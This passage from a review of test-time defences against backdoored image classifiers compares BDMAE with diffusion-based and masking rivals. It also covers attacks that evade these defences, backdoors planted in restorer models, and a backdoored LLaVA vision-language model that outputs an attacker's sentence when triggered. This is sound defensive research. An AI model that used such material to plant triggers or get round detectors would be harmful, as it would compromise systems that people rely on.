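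Sun and colleagues tried other transformations on CIFAR-10 images with a 2×2 trigger, including flips, contrast changes and random noise. Mild transformations didn't stop the attack, and those strong enough to stop it damaged clean images unacceptably. A defence called Suppression adds noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label, but it too depends on choosing the right amount of noise. DeepSweep first retrains the classifier on transformed images so that it adapts to them, which requires clean images and access to the weights. *Lite-BD* (2026) applies simple transformations in several stages.

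PatchCleanser hides parts of the image without redrawing them. It was designed to stop adversarial patches, patterns that fool even a classifier without a backdoor. It moves a blank rectangle across the image and queries the classifier at each position. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If one position gives a different label, the rectangle may have covered the patch, so PatchCleanser keeps it there and moves a second rectangle across the image. If the new label stays the same throughout, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label from the first round.

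This test often fails on backdoored images. The second rectangle sometimes hides so much of the object that the classifier gives an unrelated wrong label. One such label is enough to fail the test, and PatchCleanser then falls back on the majority label, which is the attacker's. Sun and colleagues wrote a variant that takes a vote in these cases. It recovered more triggered images but misclassified many more clean ones, probably because a first rectangle that covers the object in a clean image can produce a wrong label, which most of the second-round labels may then repeat. Both versions also assume that one small rectangle can cover the whole trigger, which is false for checkerboards in four corners and for many fragmented IAB triggers.

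### Locating a trigger and redrawing only that region

Februus, the white-box filter by Doan and colleagues, finds the suspect region with a single GradCAM heat map. GradCAM uses the classifier's gradients to show which parts of the image contributed most to the predicted label. In a triggered image, these parts probably include the trigger. Februus cuts out the regions that score above a threshold, and a separately trained GAN fills the holes.

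In a clean image, the hottest part of the map is usually the object, so Februus removes the best evidence for the correct label and relies on the GAN to redraw it. A lower threshold removes more of the image, which helps with triggered images and hurts clean ones. Doan and colleagues chose the threshold for each dataset using held-out images. Sun and colleagues had no such images in their blind setting, so they tried three thresholds and reported the best result for each attack, which favours Februus. They also replaced GradCAM with two newer versions that work better on deep networks.

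Februus is also limited by its GAN, which must be able to generate plausible replacements for missing content. Doan and colleagues released GANs for some datasets but not for ImageNet, so Sun and colleagues could not test Februus on ImageNet. BDMAE uses a general-purpose MAE, so it does not need a GAN for each dataset.

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) tests whether an image has a trigger and redraws it only if the test is positive. It protects users of an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The user trains a classifier on these vectors. The defender can't see the encoder's weights but can query it and get the full vector, which is much more informative than the single label available to BDMAE.

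TrojanDec moves a square mask across the image and records how similar each masked version's feature vector is to the original's. On 32×32 images, the mask is 15 pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time, which gives 324 positions if it stays inside the image. TrojanDec fills every mask with new random pixels, because an attacker who knew a fixed fill pattern could use it as the trigger.

If the image has a trigger, the similarities should fall into two groups. In one example, most were below 0.7 when the mask covered at least a quarter of the trigger, and most of the others were above 0.9. A clean image should give only one group. To decide between one group and two, TrojanDec uses the gap statistic:

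G(K) = (1/B) · Σ log W*_K,b − log W_K

Here W_K measures how widely the similarities spread within their groups after a clustering algorithm sorts them into K groups. W*_K,b is the same quantity for the b-th of B artificial datasets with evenly spread values. A large G(K) means the real similarities form much tighter groups than evenly spread values would. TrojanDec treats the image as clean if G(1) ≥ G(2) − s, where s allows for random variation among the artificial datasets.

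One method passes clean images on unchanged. For a suspect image, it picks the masked version whose features differ most from the original's, assuming that this mask hides the whole trigger. A diffusion model then redraws the masked square and keeps the other pixels.

Therefore, only false alarms harm clean images. In the main tests on small images, at most 1.11% of clean images caused one. With two widely used encoders, from Google and OpenAI, the rate ranged from 0.10% to 3.20%. Each false alarm is damaging because a 15×15 square covers 22% of a 32×32 image and may contain the object.

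A trigger slightly larger than the mask still splits the similarities into two groups, because covering a quarter of the trigger is enough. If the mask is too large, every position hides much of the trigger, so all the similarities fall together and the second group disappears. Liu and colleagues designed the method for patch triggers and leave other kinds to future work.

### Redrawing the whole image with a diffusion model

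A global trigger leaves no single region to cut out, so several defences redraw everything. They use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. After t steps of added noise, an image x becomes

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

where z is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. The model learns to estimate z from x_t. It can then start from a noisy image and work backwards, one step at a time, to an image that looks natural.

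DiffPure adds a small amount of noise to the incoming image and runs this reverse process. It was designed to remove adversarial perturbations, which are changes too faint to notice. Noise easily hides these changes, and the model is unlikely to recreate them. A bright trigger patch is much harder to hide, and enough noise to erase it would also erase real features of similar size and contrast, such as the digits on a traffic sign.

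In Sun and colleagues' examples, DiffPure changed people's expressions and facial features and did not always recover the digits on signs, while trigger patterns remained visible. They used a public diffusion model for 256×256 images, so they had to enlarge small images first, and the restored versions of those differed most from the originals. An MAE can also fill in wrong details, but BDMAE limits them to the patches it masks.

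ZIP, short for zero-shot image purification, disrupts the trigger with a fixed transformation instead of relying on noise alone. It blurs the image or removes its colour, and a pretrained diffusion model restores the lost detail. However, many different originals give the same transformed image. A red object and a green one of equal brightness look identical in grey, and two faces may differ only in details that a blur removes. The diffusion model produces one plausible original, which may be the wrong one. Yu and colleagues show examples in which ZIP altered people, parachutes and statues.

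Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) object in *ODPure* to the fixed strength of such transformations. A setting mild enough to preserve fine detail may leave the trigger working, while one strong enough to break the trigger reliably may destroy edges and textures that the diffusion model cannot recover. Their argument concerns object detectors, which need sharp edges to place their boxes, but it applies to any classifier whose classes differ in small details.

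SampDetox adds noise at two strengths because its designers observed that faint triggers stop working after a little noise, while conspicuous ones need much more. It applies 20 steps of noise to the whole image and 120 steps to regions it flags as conspicuous triggers. It finds these regions by measuring structural similarity, the kind of comparison behind BDMAE's image score. With the original noise schedule for 1,000-step diffusion models, 20 steps would add noise with a standard deviation of about 4% of the brightness range, and 120 steps about 19%. If SampDetox mistakes a clean region for a trigger, that region gets the stronger noise, and the diffusion model may redraw it differently.

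*BDFirewall* identifies the opposite error, in which SampDetox applies too little noise to remove a trigger. A BadNets patch completely replaces the pixels it covers, but it covers so few that the image as a whole keeps almost the same structure. SampDetox may therefore treat the patch as a faint trigger.

DataElixir combines a detector based on predicted labels with diffusion. It is mainly for cleaning poisoned training data, but it can also process incoming images. Like TrojanDec, it leaves an image unchanged if the detector finds nothing, which preserves most clean images. If the detector misses a triggered image, the trigger reaches the classifier intact. When DataElixir redraws an image, it can make the same kinds of error as the other diffusion methods, and Yu and colleagues show one example with altered facial details.

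Their own method, SemPurify, tries to reduce such errors by giving the restorer information about what the image contains. It first runs the image through the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network that produces word tags for the objects and scenes in a photograph. RAM also supplies its internal feature vectors, called embeddings. SemPurify then blurs the image to disrupt the trigger. Finally, a text-to-image diffusion model redraws the image, using the blurred version for the layout, the tags for the main content, and the embeddings for finer visual detail.

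RAM tags the image while the trigger is still in it. Yu and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the backdoor is in the classifier and not in RAM. In their example, a backdoored classifier labels an image of a church "dog" when the trigger is present. With the trigger added, RAM kept all its original tags and added "daylight" and "lead to", but not "dog". Yu and colleagues assume that RAM is trustworthy, and the argument depends on this. The argument is also weaker when the trigger is a faint cartoon spread over the whole picture, since RAM may correctly recognise the cartoon as content.

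Tags alone are a poor guide because the same words fit many different pictures. On photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy under the BadNets attack was 68.8% with tags alone and 83.2% with embeddings alone. Adding tags to the embeddings left this at 83.2%, but raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 79.4% against the cartoon trigger and lowered it from 82.4% to 76.9% against WaNet.

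### Treating different triggers in sequence

BDFirewall divides triggers into three groups by how strongly they change the area they cover: patches, blends, and almost invisible triggers such as WaNet's warps. It has a separate treatment for each group and applies all three to every image.

To remove patch triggers, BDFirewall uses a segmentation network to mark which pixels look clean and a second network to redraw the others. It trains both on clean images with artificial patches of random shape, colour and position added. The segmentation network often made mistakes around the edges of the patches, so BDFirewall also includes a correction step that uses the clean features of each image.

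To remove blended triggers, BDFirewall trains a network to treat the clean content of an image as noise and strip it away, leaving an estimate of the trigger. BDFirewall then subtracts this estimate from the incoming image. Its designers reason that triggers are too varied to learn, while the content of clean images is more consistent. The training blends mix a clean image x with an artificial trigger Δ in the same way as a blended attack, with a random blend ratio w between 0.1 and 0.4. The network's target output is Δ for a blend and zero for a clean image.

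The published formulas are not quite consistent. Recovering x from the blend would require subtracting w · Δ and dividing the result by 1 − w, but BDFirewall subtracts the network's estimate of Δ itself. The code may handle the scaling differently. Either way, the network's output for a clean image is subtracted from that image, so any nonzero output damages it.

The last treatment adds 20 steps of noise and removes it with a diffusion model, as SampDetox does for faint triggers. It comes last because adding noise to the whole image earlier would blur the sharp local differences that reveal a patch and mix a blended trigger more thoroughly with the picture.

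BDFirewall never queries the classifier, so a cloud customer doesn't pay for the extra predictions that BDMAE makes. But the defender needs a small set of clean images representative of the task. A segmentation network trained on such images might mistake an unfamiliar but genuine object, such as a sticker on a car, for a patch.

### Changing the labels along with the image

All the methods so far try to give the classifier an image that it will still label correctly. A classifier converts an image into internal features before it chooses a label, and *REFINE* (2025) argues that a transformation defends better if it moves those features further from their original position. But if the labels keep their meanings, a transformed picture of a dog must stay among the features that the classifier associates with dogs. A mild transformation can meet this requirement but may leave the trigger's influence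 in place, while a drastic one can break the trigger but also causes the classifier to mislabel clean images.

REFINE trains a network to transform every input, and loosens the limit by using a separate mapping to give the classifier's labels new meanings. For instance, the classifier might label the transformed picture of a dog "truck", which the mapping translates back to "dog". The transformed picture therefore no longer has to stay close to what the classifier originally learned as a dog. Training also uses a supervised contrastive loss, which draws the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Giving a fixed network a new task by changing its inputs and reading its outputs differently is called model reprogramming.

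The approach relaxes the trade-off but does not fit the blind setting. Yu and colleagues left REFINE out of their black-box comparison because it depends on clean images from the same distribution as the classifier's task. Its transformation may also work badly on clean images unlike those it was trained on. The transformed image only has to work with one classifier and one mapping, so it may be useless to a person or another program.

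### Masks and purification beyond image classifiers

Other defences mask inputs without redrawing the hidden parts. BackdoorIDS (March 2026) detects triggered inputs by masking more and more of each input. SpeechGuard (Xin and Lv, 2026; first presented at a 2024 conference) applies masks to sound. It converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows the sound's energy at each moment and frequency. An adapted version of STRIP first picks out suspicious recordings. An autoencoder then produces a value between 0 and 1 for every cell, and SpeechGuard multiplies the spectrogram by these values to suppress the trigger.

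This works if speech and trigger occupy different cells, as they do when the trigger is an ultrasonic pulse. Where they overlap, suppressing the trigger also removes speech, and nothing restores it. Xin and Lv train the autoencoder with target masks that compare the energy of the clean speech with that of the trigger. A blind defender would not have these two signals separately.

ODPure protects object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that are not there. ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and compression, at three strengths each. A diffusion model restores each copy, and the detector processes all of them. ODPure then groups nearby boxes with the same label, discards groups with too few boxes, and keeps the box with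 the highest confidence score from each remaining group.

Zeng and colleagues expect real objects to reappear in most of the corrupted copies, while a trigger survives only some corruptions. They therefore don't have to choose one transformation in advance, but an object that the detector finds in only a few copies may be removed along with the false detections. The procedure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, which is too slow for a moving car. A plain white patch also survives the corruptions better than a patterned one. On COCO, with the YOLO detector, the white patch still made the detector mislabel objects in 62.3% of attempts, compared with 1.5% for a chessboard patch.

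## Later comparisons on the same attacks

Since 2023, other groups have compared BDMAE with their own defences. Yu and colleagues tested it alongside ShrinkPad, ZIP, DataElixir, SampDetox and their own method, SemPurify. They used 34-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). For each dataset they prepared five backdoors: a BadNets patch, a PhysicalBA patch, random noise blended over the full image, a cartoon blended over the full image, and a WaNet warp.

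### Averages over the five attacks

All figures in this table are percentages. The undefended clean accuracies also include a sixth network with no backdoor, which changes them by less than 0.2 points.

| Defence | Clean accuracy: CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Attack success: CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 98.1 | 86.2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 89.9 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 21.9 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
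| BDMAE | 88.3 | 97.3 | 80.7 | 40.3 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| ZIP | 75.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 | 94.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 | 51.9 | 85.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 | 90.8 | 83.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

On small images, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by about one point. ZIP lowered it by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on GTSRB, and SampDetox lowered it by 11 and 46 points, respectively. Only DataElixir, which redraws just the images it flags, did slightly better than BDMAE on CIFAR-10.

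The order is different on Imagenette, where BDMAE lost 5.5 points, more than any defence except ShrinkPad. Methods that treat the whole image do better on large photographs, probably because a little noise or blur destroys less of the information the classifier uses. BDMAE may still redraw up to a quarter of the picture.

BDMAE also had the highest average attack success rate of the six defences on every dataset. That average combines triggers that BDMAE removes almost completely with others that it hardly affects.

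### Results for each trigger

These are the attack success rates, in percent, that remained after BDMAE:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| PhysicalBA patch | 16.1 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| Noise blended over the image | 30.5 | 17.7 | 57.0 |
| Cartoon blended over the image | 97.0 | 98.2 | 0.7 |
| WaNet warp | 57.3 | 14.6 | 98.4 |

BDMAE did as well against BadNets patches as originally reported. With BDMAE, the model correctly classified 97.7% of triggered GTSRB signs, compared with 92.8% with SemPurify and 88.3% with ZIP. Even by the SemPurify paper's own results, BDMAE is the better choice of the two for a defender who expects only small patches on small images.

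PhysicalBA also uses a patch, but it trains the classifier on transformed triggers. The classifier may therefore learn to respond to incomplete or distorted triggers, so that a remnant left by BDMAE is enough to activate the backdoor. If so, it is surprising that the attack almost never succeeded on traffic signs.

### Why a local search misses a global trigger

A trigger spread over the whole image touches all 196 tokens, so each random mask leaves 49 visible tokens that all contain part of it. If those tokens are enough to keep the classifier on the attacker's label, the label never changes and the label score provides no information about the trigger.

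The image score can fail for a related reason. When the trigger is in every visible token, the MAE can continue the outlines and colours of a faint cartoon into the masked patches, or draw hidden edges to fit the slightly displaced ones around them. The restoration then resembles the triggered image about as closely as a clean image's restoration resembles the clean image, so no region stands out.

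Even perfect scores would not solve the problem, because the 25% limit leaves at least three quarters of a full-image trigger in place.

Random noise is easier to disrupt than a cartoon because the MAE cannot predict noise. It fills in smooth patches where the image is noisy, so the image score is probably high over much of the picture, and BDMAE replaces as much as the limit allows. This could explain why the noise attack succeeded on 30.5% of CIFAR-10 images and the cartoon attack on 97.0%. But only 30.1% of the noisy images were classified correctly, so about four in ten got a wrong label other than the attacker's.

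The cartoon on Imagenette, a blue elephant instead of Hello Kitty, does not fit this account. BDMAE reduced its attack success rate from 84.4% to 0.7%, but only 42.7% of the images got their true label, compared with a clean accuracy of 79.5% for the same network under BDMAE. Yu and colleagues do not explain this result.

These failures are consistent with the original paper, in which Sun and colleagues claim only that BDMAE works on local triggers. For triggers that cover the whole image, they suggest transforming the image before applying BDMAE, but leave this to future work. The later comparisons do not test that combination. It might remove more triggers, but it would probably lose BDMAE's advantage on clean small images, since ZIP, which begins with such a transformation, lost far more clean accuracy on those images than BDMAE did.

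### Similarity scores that reward a surviving trigger

Yu and colleagues also measured how closely each purified image matched the image before purification, using measures that included structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. BDMAE scored highest of all the defences on structural similarity under every attack. Its best score was 0.99, against WaNet, although that attack still succeeded on 57.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.4% of Imagenette images.

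Yu and colleagues explain that BDMAE keeps everything it does not identify as a trigger. When it misses the trigger, the output closely resembles the input because the trigger is still there, and a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score for similarity.

Conversely, a defence that succeeds against a noise trigger gets a low similarity score, because removing the noise changes pixels all over the image. SemPurify scored only 0.45 on images with blended noise, but more than 82% of them were classified correctly on each dataset. The measure is more informative for clean images, where any change is unwanted. BDMAE scored 0.93 on these, SemPurify 0.86 and SampDetox 0.76.

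### Results on CLIP and on a model that enlarges images

CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each possible label. Yu and colleagues attacked CLIP with BadCLIP, whose trigger is an invisible perturbation. They ran the tests on OxfordPets (photographs of cats and dogs) and Caltech101 (images of everyday objects).

On OxfordPets, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 86.8%, and 49.3% of attacks still succeeded. On Caltech101, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 86.2%, and 35.6% of attacks still succeeded. BDMAE had the lowest clean accuracy of the six defences on both datasets. SemPurify had a clean accuracy of 93.4% on OxfordPets and 91.3% on Caltech101, with attack success rates of 3.2% and 0.2%. BDMAE's loss may be larger on OxfordPets because breeds of cat and dog often differ in small details that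 an MAE can redraw wrongly.

BDMAE did worse still on a backdoored network that enlarges low-resolution photographs. On clean inputs, BDMAE lowered the structural similarity between the network's output and the correct high-resolution images from 0.89 to 0.54, the lowest score of the five defences tested. Because the network returns an image rather than a label, BDMAE cannot compute its usual label score, so this test is weak evidence about how it works with a classifier.

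### Measured speed

Yu and colleagues timed the defences on 50 Imagenette photographs of 256×256 pixels, using one Nvidia A100 graphics card:

| Defence | Seconds per image | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.005 | 101 MB |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 452 MB |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5,765 MB |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 1,579 MB |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 1,737 MB |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 1,632 MB |

BDMAE is the fastest of the methods that use a restorer, and it needs the least memory. Many of its 50 or so MAE passes can run in parallel, while a diffusion model's steps have to run one after another.

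The advantage may disappear when the classifier is a cloud service. Even if the service accepts several images at once and the defender refines both scores in parallel, BDMAE needs at least 12 replies in sequence: one for the incoming image and its 25 masked versions, ten for the refinement rounds, and one for the purified image. At a tenth of a second per reply, that adds 1.2 seconds. ZIP and SemPurify need only one reply.

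### A test on models that describe images

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried BDMAE on models that write text about an image. In these models, an image encoder analyses the picture, a small adapter converts the result into vectors called visual tokens, and a language model processes these together with the user's prompt. These visual tokens are different from the squares in the MAE's grid.

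The attacker in this study controls the adapter's training. Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples, half of them with a trigger. In the patch and warp attacks, the backdoored model replaced its normal answer with "You have been hacked lol."

Their own defence, CleanSight, works on the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In the middle layers, a model normally gives far more attention to the prompt than to the image. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this, and that the extra attention goes to the visual tokens where the trigger is. They call this attention stealing. CleanSight measures it separately for each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of weights:

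S = (attention to visual tokens) / (attention to prompt tokens)

CleanSight collects these ratios from three middle layers into a list s and computes how far they are from normal:

d(s) = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each ratio over 200 clean examples, and ‖·‖ is the length of the resulting vector. Dividing by σ prevents ratios that naturally vary a lot from dominating the result. If d(s) is higher than it is for 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the image as triggered. It then leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks attention to every visual token that received too much attention from any head.

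Zhang and colleagues measured how useful the model remains on clean images. They scored its captions on COCO and Flickr8k with CIDEr, which compares the phrases in a generated caption with those in human-written captions of the same picture and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100 because they are not percentages. Zhang and colleagues scored the model's answers to questions about images in VQAv2 with the V-score, which measures agreement with human answers.

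| Dataset and trigger | Attack success: none | BDMAE | CleanSight | Clean utility: none | BDMAE | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, patch | 99.2% | 27.0% | 0% | 135.7 | 128.8 | 133.3 |
| COCO, warp | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.4% | 126.9 | 58.0 | 126.9 |
| Flickr8k, patch | 99.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% | 133.2 | 99.8 | 131.2 |
| Flickr8k, warp | 98.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 126.6 | 62.1 | 120.9 |
| VQAv2, patch | 100% | 88.3% | 0% | 62.9 | 29.3 | 62.6 |
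| VQAv2, warp | 100% | 99.2% | 0% | 68.1 | 5.7 | 68.1 |

BDMAE did not stop the WaNet warp at all, and it cut caption quality by at least half. Even the 30-pixel patch usually survived BDMAE on datasets other than COCO. Other defences that alter pixels also did poorly against patches, and none of them brought the attack success rate below 80% on VQAv2. But ZIP was much better than BDMAE against warps, with attack success rates of 5.9% on COCO and 2.0% on Flickr8k.

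Zhang and colleagues tested BDMAE with only its image score, because the label score requires a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, and a vision-language model writes sentences. When Sun and colleagues used the image score alone with the Large MAE on ImageNet50, a 2×2 patch still worked on 52.9% of images, compared with 0.5% for the full method. The poor results on patches may therefore come largely from the missing label score.

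The large utility loss under WaNet needs another explanation, because COCO captions suffer far less at the same image score when the backdoor uses a patch. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoored model sometimes wrote the attacker's sentence for clean images that a defence had altered. They also trained the WaNet backdoor without the extra random warps that teach a network to recognise one specific warp, so the model may have learned to respond to slight blurring or distortion in general, which an MAE can also produce. Results with plain blurring support this on VQAv2, where blurring lowered clean utility from 68.1 to 27.5 with the WaNet backdoor but only from 62.9 to 59.0 with the patch backdoor. However, blurring did little harm to captions, so the explanation is uncertain.

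CleanSight also cannot replace BDMAE in the blind setting, because it requires access to the model's internal attention and a set of clean examples. With only about ten examples, it can wrongly flag nearly 20% of clean inputs.

### How well the tests agree

*REFINE* reports another comparison, using seven attacks on 18-layer ResNets. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lowered average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 90.0%, a smaller loss than under ShrinkPad or ZIP. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 55.5%, a loss almost twice ZIP's and more than three times ShrinkPad's.

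BDMAE again removed most BadNets patches, with attack success rates of 3.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on the ImageNet subset. WaNet succeeded on 99.9% and 94.8% of images, and the blended attack on 84.8% and 96.1%. BATT, which uses image rotation as its trigger, succeeded on every image in both datasets. This is unsurprising because a rotated image contains no patch to remove and BDMAE does not undo the rotation.

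Yu and colleagues' and *REFINE*'s estimates of BDMAE's clean-accuracy loss closely match the original ones, even though the researchers were proposing rival methods and had a reason to present BDMAE unfavourably. On ten ImageNet classes, the loss was 5.5 points in Yu and colleagues' test and 5.6 with the Large MAE in the original paper. On fifty classes, it was 11.9 points in *REFINE* and 11.4 in the original. The tests also consistently show that BDMAE removes ordinary patch triggers but often fails on global ones, though the failure rates vary.

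The results for competing methods are much less consistent. With ZIP as the defence, BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 0.9% of images in Yu and colleagues' test, 19.1% in *REFINE*, 81.1% in *BDFirewall* and 100% in *Lite-BD*. With SampDetox, they succeeded on 1.0% in Yu and colleagues' test, 14.1% in *BDFirewall* and 98.8% in *Lite-BD*. Different patches and defence settings may explain much of this variation. Yu and colleagues based their attack settings on those in the ZIP paper, which may have helped ZIP.

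How BDMAE ranks against ZIP or SampDetox therefore depends heavily on who ran the test. Yu and colleagues' paper also gives two different figures for SemPurify's clean accuracy on Imagenette with the WaNet backdoor, about 81.8% in the main comparison and 76.9% in the test of its components, although both use the full method.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in these comparisons were not tailored to BDMAE. An attacker who knows that a customer uses it may not need a new attack, since existing global triggers often evade it. A defense that works well on patches offers little protection against an attacker who can choose a different kind of trigger.

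Local triggers can also survive BDMAE. Adaptive-Patch was designed to evade defences that look for poisoned images in a network's internal features, not to evade BDMAE. *REFINE* reports that it still succeeded on 69.4% of images from the ImageNet subset and 10.3% of CIFAR-10 images after BDMAE. A defender could hide more of each image, but in *REFINE*'s test with BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, increasing BDMAE's masking ratio reduced clean accuracy as well as attack success.

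Two of the rival methods have been tested against attackers who knew how they worked. In *REFINE*, the attacker simulated the defence while training the backdoor. Only about 1% of attacks succeeded, and the additional training lowered the undefended classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5%. REFINE benefits because the defender can choose a private label mapping and train a private transformation. Less of BDMAE is secret. Its masks are random, but its MAE weights and thresholds are public.

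Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against backdoors trained to keep the model's attention looking normal. At most 7.4% of these attacks succeeded. They argue that a trigger has to attract attention to work, so hiding this signal also weakens the backdoor. In both cases, the designers of the defence also designed the attacks, and an outside attacker might find a better one.

Keeping the choice of defence secret may not help much either, judging by research on adversarial perturbations, which need no backdoor. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) created perturbations using one diffusion-based purifier and tried them unchanged on other purifiers. No pixel value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 255, but the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against defences based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The study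 did not test backdoor triggers or masked autoencoders.

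## Whether a pretrained restorer only moves the security problem

BDMAE protects users from a classifier that somebody else trained by adding an MAE that somebody else also trained. This invites an objection:

1. Good results on ordinary images are not enough reason to trust a classifier, because whoever trained it or supplied its training data could have planted a backdoor.
2. The same applies to the restorer. Another party trained it, often on images from the web, and users judge it by how well it restores ordinary images.
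3. The defence is only safe if the restorer has no backdoor.
4. The defence therefore assumes about one model what it refuses to assume about the other.

The premises are hard to dispute, and many defences besides BDMAE depend on the same assumption. SemPurify relies on its tagging network. *DEFUSE* (2026), which looks for triggered inputs to a suspicious image encoder, uses public models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and the encoder DINOv2. Such defences can still be useful, depending on what a tampered restorer can do and whether the user has better reasons to trust the restorer than the classifier.

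### Attacks on restorers

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*. They tampered with diffusion models that clean images in the same way as DiffPure, and placed them in front of classifiers that had no backdoor. The table gives the share of triggered images that got the attacker's label, and the accuracy on clean images:

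| Dataset | Attack success: honest restorer | Tampered restorer | Clean accuracy: honest restorer | Tampered restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 77.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 18.7% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

The tampered models also still did the job users would install them for. On CIFAR-10 images with adversarial perturbations, accuracy was 84.5% with the tampered model and 86.3% with the untampered one. A user who tested the restorer on clean and adversarial images would notice almost nothing wrong, just as testing on validation images does not reveal a BadNets backdoor.

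An attacker can tamper with a generic restorer without knowing which classifier it will protect, so one tampered restorer can endanger many classifiers. Li and colleagues designed their attack using only an 18-layer ResNet. On triggered CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 67.5% of the time with a 50-layer ResNet but only 10.4% with a Vision Transformer. On ImageNet, it succeeded 70.2% of the time with the 50-layer ResNet and 41.6% with the Vision Transformer.

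The attack worked best with a faint trigger over the whole image. A version with a 5×5 patch still succeeded on 73.8% of CIFAR-10 images, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.2% to 80.6%, a drop that a careful user might notice.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, attacked the MAE itself. They altered the weights of the public Base model, which comes from the same repository as BDMAE's, and of a similar model called CAE. Classifiers they built on these encoders gave the attacker's label to between 66.3% and 99.2% of triggered images. They tried three kinds of detection, which examined the training data, the model and the inputs, and none found this attack.

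Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only add images to the unlabelled training data. With one trigger per image, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 2.8 percentage points above the baseline, probably because the random masks often hid the trigger during training. With nine triggers per image, the rate reached 98.9%. The models in these tests were trained on only 20 ImageNet classes, so the results may not carry over to an MAE trained on all 1,000.

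*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack on diffusion models that learn from unlabelled images. The attack counts as successful when the model's output closely resembles an image the attacker chose. According to the paper's supplement, the success rate stayed above 91% against three existing defences. These tests did not use the models to purify inputs for a classifier.

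None of these studies used a tampered MAE in BDMAE, and neither did Sun and colleagues. Shen's team discarded the decoder and measured the labels predicted by classifiers built on the encoder. Their results show that an attacker can corrupt the encoder without detection, but they don't show what the decoder would then reconstruct.

A tampered MAE can do less in BDMAE than a tampered diffusion model can do in a diffusion purifier. The MAE supplies the pixels for at most 49 of the final image's 196 tokens, while a diffusion purifier redraws the whole image. The MAE also cannot respond to a trigger that the mask hides completely. But it could respond to a signal elsewhere in the image, and 49 tokens are more than enough to hold a small trigger. Only an experiment could show how much protection these limits give.

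### Reasons to trust the restorer more

A customer of a cloud service has to use the provider's classifier but can choose the restorer and inspect its weights. The developers of the public MAE also did not train it for any particular customer's task. Sun and colleagues present the use of "abundant public foundation models" as an advantage of their approach because it requires little data from the defender.

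BDMAE also uses the MAE's weights unchanged, so an attacker can't corrupt the model through fine-tuning data. A defender who fine-tunes a restorer for a new task has to trust the new data as well as the model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images of which 1% were poisoned, classifiers mislabelled 74.9% of triggered images after purification. With 0.3% poisoned, they mislabelled 41.5%.

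Publishing a model does not mean that anyone has checked it. An attacker can download a public model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. Li's team cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Users can lower this risk by downloading the file from its original publisher and comparing its checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. These steps do not help if the publisher's own training data was poisoned.

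One restorer can serve many classifiers, so inspecting it thoroughly might be worth the effort. A company that buys 20 classifiers from different suppliers could vet one MAE instead of all 20, most of which it may be unable to inspect. But if the inspection missed a backdoor in the MAE, all 20 systems would be exposed.

The inspection methods are not yet very reliable. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) recommends closely inspecting generative models from unverified suppliers before any critical use, but found no single check that caught every attack. Elijah and TERD are tools for detecting backdoors in diffusion models. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), which proposes a rival tool, both work well only on simple triggers such as a white square. *BadRSSD* reports that Elijah had a detection rate of 82% to 100%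 against an older attack but only 5% to 18% against BadRSSD.

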